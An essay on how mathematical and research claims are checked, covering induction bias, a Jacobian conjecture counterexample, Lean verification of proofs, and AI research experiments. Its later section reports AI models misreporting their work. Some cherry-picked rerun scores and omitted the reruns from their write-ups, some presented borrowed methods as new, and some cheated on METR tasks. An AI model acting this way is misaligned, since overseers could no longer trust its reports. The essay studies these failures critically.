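The philosopher Alan Baker argued in *Is There a Problem of Induction for Mathematics?* (2007) that confirmed cases alone give no good reason to believe a claim about all numbers. A sample supports a generalisation only if it isn't biased in a way that matters, as a sample of babies would be in a study of human height. People who test conjectures start with the smallest numbers and work upwards, so every number they have checked is tiny compared with almost all the others.

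Littlewood's proof shows how the size of the numbers checked can matter. π(*x*) overtakes li(*x*) because of fluctuations whose peaks, relative to the usual gap between the two, grow roughly as ln ln ln *x*. This quantity is 1.33 when *x* is 10¹⁹ and only 1.89 when *x* is 10³¹⁶. A computer that works upwards from 2 therefore checks only numbers for which the growth has barely begun.

Baker is right about the bias, but a search that finds no counterexample still rules out one in the range searched. Suppose a mathematician gives a conjecture an even chance of being true, and thinks that if it is false, the smallest counterexample is equally likely to be within reach of computers or beyond it. If a complete search of the numbers within reach finds no counterexample, the probability that the conjecture is true rises from one half to two thirds. It can go no higher without other evidence, because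 the search can't detect a counterexample beyond that range.

The other evidence was against Pólya's conjecture. Albert Ingham proved in 1942 that the conjecture could be true only if there were infinitely many exact whole-number relations among the heights of the zeta function's zeros, and nobody had reason to expect such relations. A mathematician who knew this result could doubt the conjecture long before anyone found an exception.

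The table of primes is good evidence for a weaker claim, that li(*x*) is too high for nearly all *x*. Michael Rubinstein and Peter Sarnak calculated in 1994 that exceptions make up about 0.000026 per cent of numbers on a logarithmic scale, assuming the Riemann hypothesis and a further conjecture about the zeros. The table justified expecting the estimate to be too high at the next value tested, but not at every value.

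The Riemann hypothesis had support from outside the table of zeros. André Weil proved a close analogue for a different family of zeta functions in the 1940s. Other mathematicians proved that at least a certain share of all the zeros lie on the line. Baker's objection does not apply to this kind of result, because it covers the large zeros as well as the small ones. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how a research version of Claude, asked to attempt the hypothesis, failed but improved on a longstanding lower limit for this share. The improved limit still allowed infinitely many exceptions.

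### Discovery and justification

In 1938 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach distinguished the context of discovery, how someone arrives at a claim, from the context of justification, the grounds for accepting it. The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan reportedly said that a goddess gave him formulas in dreams. Many were correct, but some were not, including claims about how accurately he could count the primes. Other mathematicians had to find proofs to learn which were correct, and a proof justified a formula regardless of where it came from.

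Numerical patterns are often more useful for discovery than for justification. Gauss's tables suggested that the percentage difference between π(*x*) and li(*x*) approaches zero as *x* grows, and in 1896 Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin independently proved it.

The source of a claim matters when nobody can check the claim itself. A biologist with an untested AlphaFold structure has to rely on how well AlphaFold predicted the structures of similar proteins in held-out tests, whereas a direct check would show whether this particular structure is correct.

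### A counterexample that takes minutes to check

The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns maps that use polynomials (sums of products of the variables) to turn one list of numbers into another. The Jacobian determinant measures how a map stretches volume near each point. If it is never zero, nearby points always have different images. The conjecture states that, for polynomial maps, a determinant that is never zero also guarantees that no two points anywhere share an image and that another polynomial map reverses the first. This guarantee doesn't hold for maps in general. In a multi-storey car park, for example, neighbouring cars stand at different places on the floor plan, but two cars on different levels may stand at the same place.

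In July 2026 Alpöge announced a counterexample that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. He did so in a social media post, which Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* quotes in its title. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, writes out the map, which sends three numbers *x*, *y* and *z* to these three:

*F₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)*

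*F₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)*

*F₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z*

The check has two parts. One is to show that two different points share an image. At (0, 0, −1/4), nearly every term is zero and the result is (−1/4, 0, 0). At (1, −3/2, 13/2), *xy* is −3/2, so 1 + *xy* and 4 + 3*xy* are both −1/2, and

*F₁ = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4*

*F₂ = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0*

*F₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.*

The two points have the same image, so no map can reverse *F*. (A third point, (−1, 3/2, 13/2), has this image too.)

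The other part is to calculate the Jacobian determinant, by working out how fast each of the three outputs changes with each of the three inputs and then combining the nine results by a fixed rule. Every term that contains *x*, *y* or *z* cancels, leaving −2. The calculation is tedious by hand, but ordinary algebra software does it at once, and Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* gives a few lines of code for it. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) verified the map with Isabelle, a program that checks formal proofs, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They dated their work the day of the announcement.

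Finding the map was much harder. Tao points out that for polynomials of degree seven in three variables, about 1,300 coefficients of the determinant must be zero, but each polynomial has only 120 coefficients to adjust. A brute-force search would have been very unlikely to succeed. The conjecture is now known to be false in three or more dimensions and is still open in two.

Anyone who has done the arithmetic can accept the result without knowing whether Fable 5 usually gets such things right. The result would hold even if the model had guessed the map or copied it from a notebook. But a model's opinion can be worthless even on a settled question. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) describes asking Claude, a couple of days after the announcement, what mathematicians had believed before the counterexample. Claude replied that no counterexample existed. Like the answer that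 the latest Olympics were in Tokyo, this matched what was public when the model was trained. It was false, though, and it concerned a claim that anyone could test by putting in three numbers.

### What a proof assistant checks

Establishing a claim about all numbers requires a proof, though a single counterexample can refute it, and a proof may be too long for people to check reliably. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es correcta sin entenderla* describes the history of the Kepler conjecture, which states that no way of stacking equal spheres is denser than a greengrocer's pile of oranges. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998. After four years, a panel of twelve referees was "99 per cent sure" that it was correct. Hales then started a project to verify every step by computer, which took until 2014.

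Most mathematicians now use Lean, a proof assistant, for this. An author writes the statement and the proof in Lean's language, usually leaving many steps implicit. A large part of the program fills in those steps, and a small part, the kernel, checks that each one follows from the axioms by the permitted rules. A bug in the large part may produce a bad proof, but the kernel should reject it. The kernel has had bugs too. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that programmers have therefore rewritten the kernel in several languages, since different versions are unlikely to share a mistake.

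Alpöge published his proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026 as about 17 million lines of Lean code with a four-page note. He wrote that he had not yet mastered all the mathematics around it, and in a later post quoted in Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* he called the code "full of garbage obviously, but compiles". In most fields, an author who said this about his own work would have trouble persuading anybody. The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of definitions and theorems.)

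They used four criteria that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out a week earlier: the formal statement is correct, the code compiles, it proves that exact statement, and it does not exploit a flaw in Lean. Andrew Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists many of the tests. All 175,187 files compiled without errors. The main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, so nobody had added the conclusion as an assumption. The copy of Mathlib matched the official one byte for byte, which rules out an altered definition of the zeta function. One independent kernel checked and accepted the full proof in 27 minutes and 42 seconds. Two of the checkers that the communities used come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false theorem, provided that standard set theory is consistent.

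These tests establish that the code proves a certain formal statement, but a person still has to read the statement to check that it means what people think it means. Suppose someone wants to prove the twin prime conjecture, which says that *p* and *p* + 2 are both prime for infinitely many *p*, but types "or" in place of "and". The formal statement then requires only that *p* or *p* + 2 is prime for infinitely many *p*. That is easy to prove, and every kernel will accept the proof, but it doesn't settle the conjecture.

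In May 2025, for example, González (2025, *MENTA v6*) announced on a Lean forum that he had formalised a statement equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis without using "sorry", the command that marks a missing proof. Within minutes, a reader replied with a line from the code that described its zeta function as a stub (a placeholder). A theorem about a placeholder may be valid but have no bearing on the primes.

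Alpöge's proof avoids this difficulty because he did not write the statement. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described the version in Mathlib more than a year earlier, before there was a proof it could have been written to suit. The statement is that if ζ(*s*) = 0, and *s* is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of *s* is ½. It is about one line long, so experts can compare it with Riemann's hypothesis even though nobody could read the 17 million lines that prove it. They must also check the definition of ζ, but many other theorems in the library depend on that definition, so someone would probably have noticed a mistake.

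A kernel rejects a proof that has a gap even if the theorem is true, so proof checkers can't supply all the labelled errors that a detector needs in Gold's game. Nor does a kernel's acceptance of a proof explain why the theorem holds. Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean to verify the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Buzzard compiled the code himself and, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it in 11 days*, said the result taught us nothing about mathematics.

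### Research without a cheap check

Fable 5, the model behind the Jacobian counterexample, also took part in an experiment on AI research, where success was much harder to judge. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the experiment, which the research group Epoch AI designed. Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each had to invent a method for the later stages of training a language model. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time and no internet access. The method had to beat a strong existing one, and the researchers compared its gain with that of a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither Fable 5 nor Sol had seen the paper that introduced that technique.

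On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain. But its method slowed training, and part of the apparent gain came from outside the task's rules. Correcting for both lowers the figure to 15 per cent, and even that seems to have come from copying earlier techniques. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

The models' write-ups gave a different impression. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs. Choosing the best score from such runs makes even a useless method look better, because scores vary by chance. For example, if the scores have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will on average be about 1.5 points above the method's true level. The models' recorded reasoning shows that they knew the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (a checkpoint is a saved version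 of a model). Its write-up mentioned them only in passing and only for some measures, and Sol's left them out. Both models also presented their methods as new and barely acknowledged the existing work behind them.

Owen and Bye say the write-ups weren't directly untrue, and they leave open whether the models meant to cheat or were confused. Either way, a claim of improvement lacked support, and someone reading only the write-up could not have known. The researchers had to go through the transcripts and results, which takes far longer than putting three numbers into a polynomial and removes much of the benefit of having a machine do the research.

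GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, scored higher than either of them, but it had probably seen the human paper in training. It searched the code it was given for the method's abbreviation, then never mentioned the method in its account. Although the score was real, the account falsely implied that the model had invented something.

Expert reviewers can check such work, but slowly. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* describes a study in which agents spent up to six days on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The papers' original authors then graded the results as conference reviewers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had also reviewed their own drafts. They found many of the same faults and never recommended acceptance, but they were milder than the experts and mostly failed to fix the faults. When several reviewing tools disagreed,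 the agents gave most weight to the most lenient one.

Automatic scoring takes less effort, but it has the same weakness as a formal statement in Lean: a program can satisfy the test without doing what the test's designer meant. The evaluation group METR tried to estimate the length of software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol can complete half the time. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the estimate was about 11 hours if attempts that cheated counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered neither figure a sound measurement.

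### Which claims have an external check

How far an outsider can check a claim depends on what it says, and often on what its author supplies with it.

| Claim | External check | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Two given points have the same image under *F* | Put in the numbers | A slip in the arithmetic |
| Every zero of a certain kind has real part ½, with a formal proof | Run several proof checkers | Whether the formal statement is the intended one |
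| Every whole number has some property, with no proof | Search for an exception | All the numbers nobody has searched |
| A new training method beats an old one | Repeat both a fixed number of times and report every run | Whether the gain carries over to other models |
| A stranger was born on 15 June | Consult a birth register | Whether the register is right |

Only the mathematical checks in the first two rows can be done with just a working computer. The others need new measurements, records or a search that may never end. Some claims can't be checked at all. If nobody wrote down what a woman had for lunch on a Tuesday ten years ago and she has forgotten, a confident answer can't be tested, whoever gives it. A calculation also can't show whether a research question is worth a year's work, though experienced people may give good reasons for their opinions.

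A proof can be checked even when the origin of its ideas is disputed. After OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster questioned whether the company had followed ideas from his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denied this and later credited both men with concurrent work on a related problem. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* notes that anyone willing to run the Lean code can check the mathematics. The code does not record where the ideas came from.
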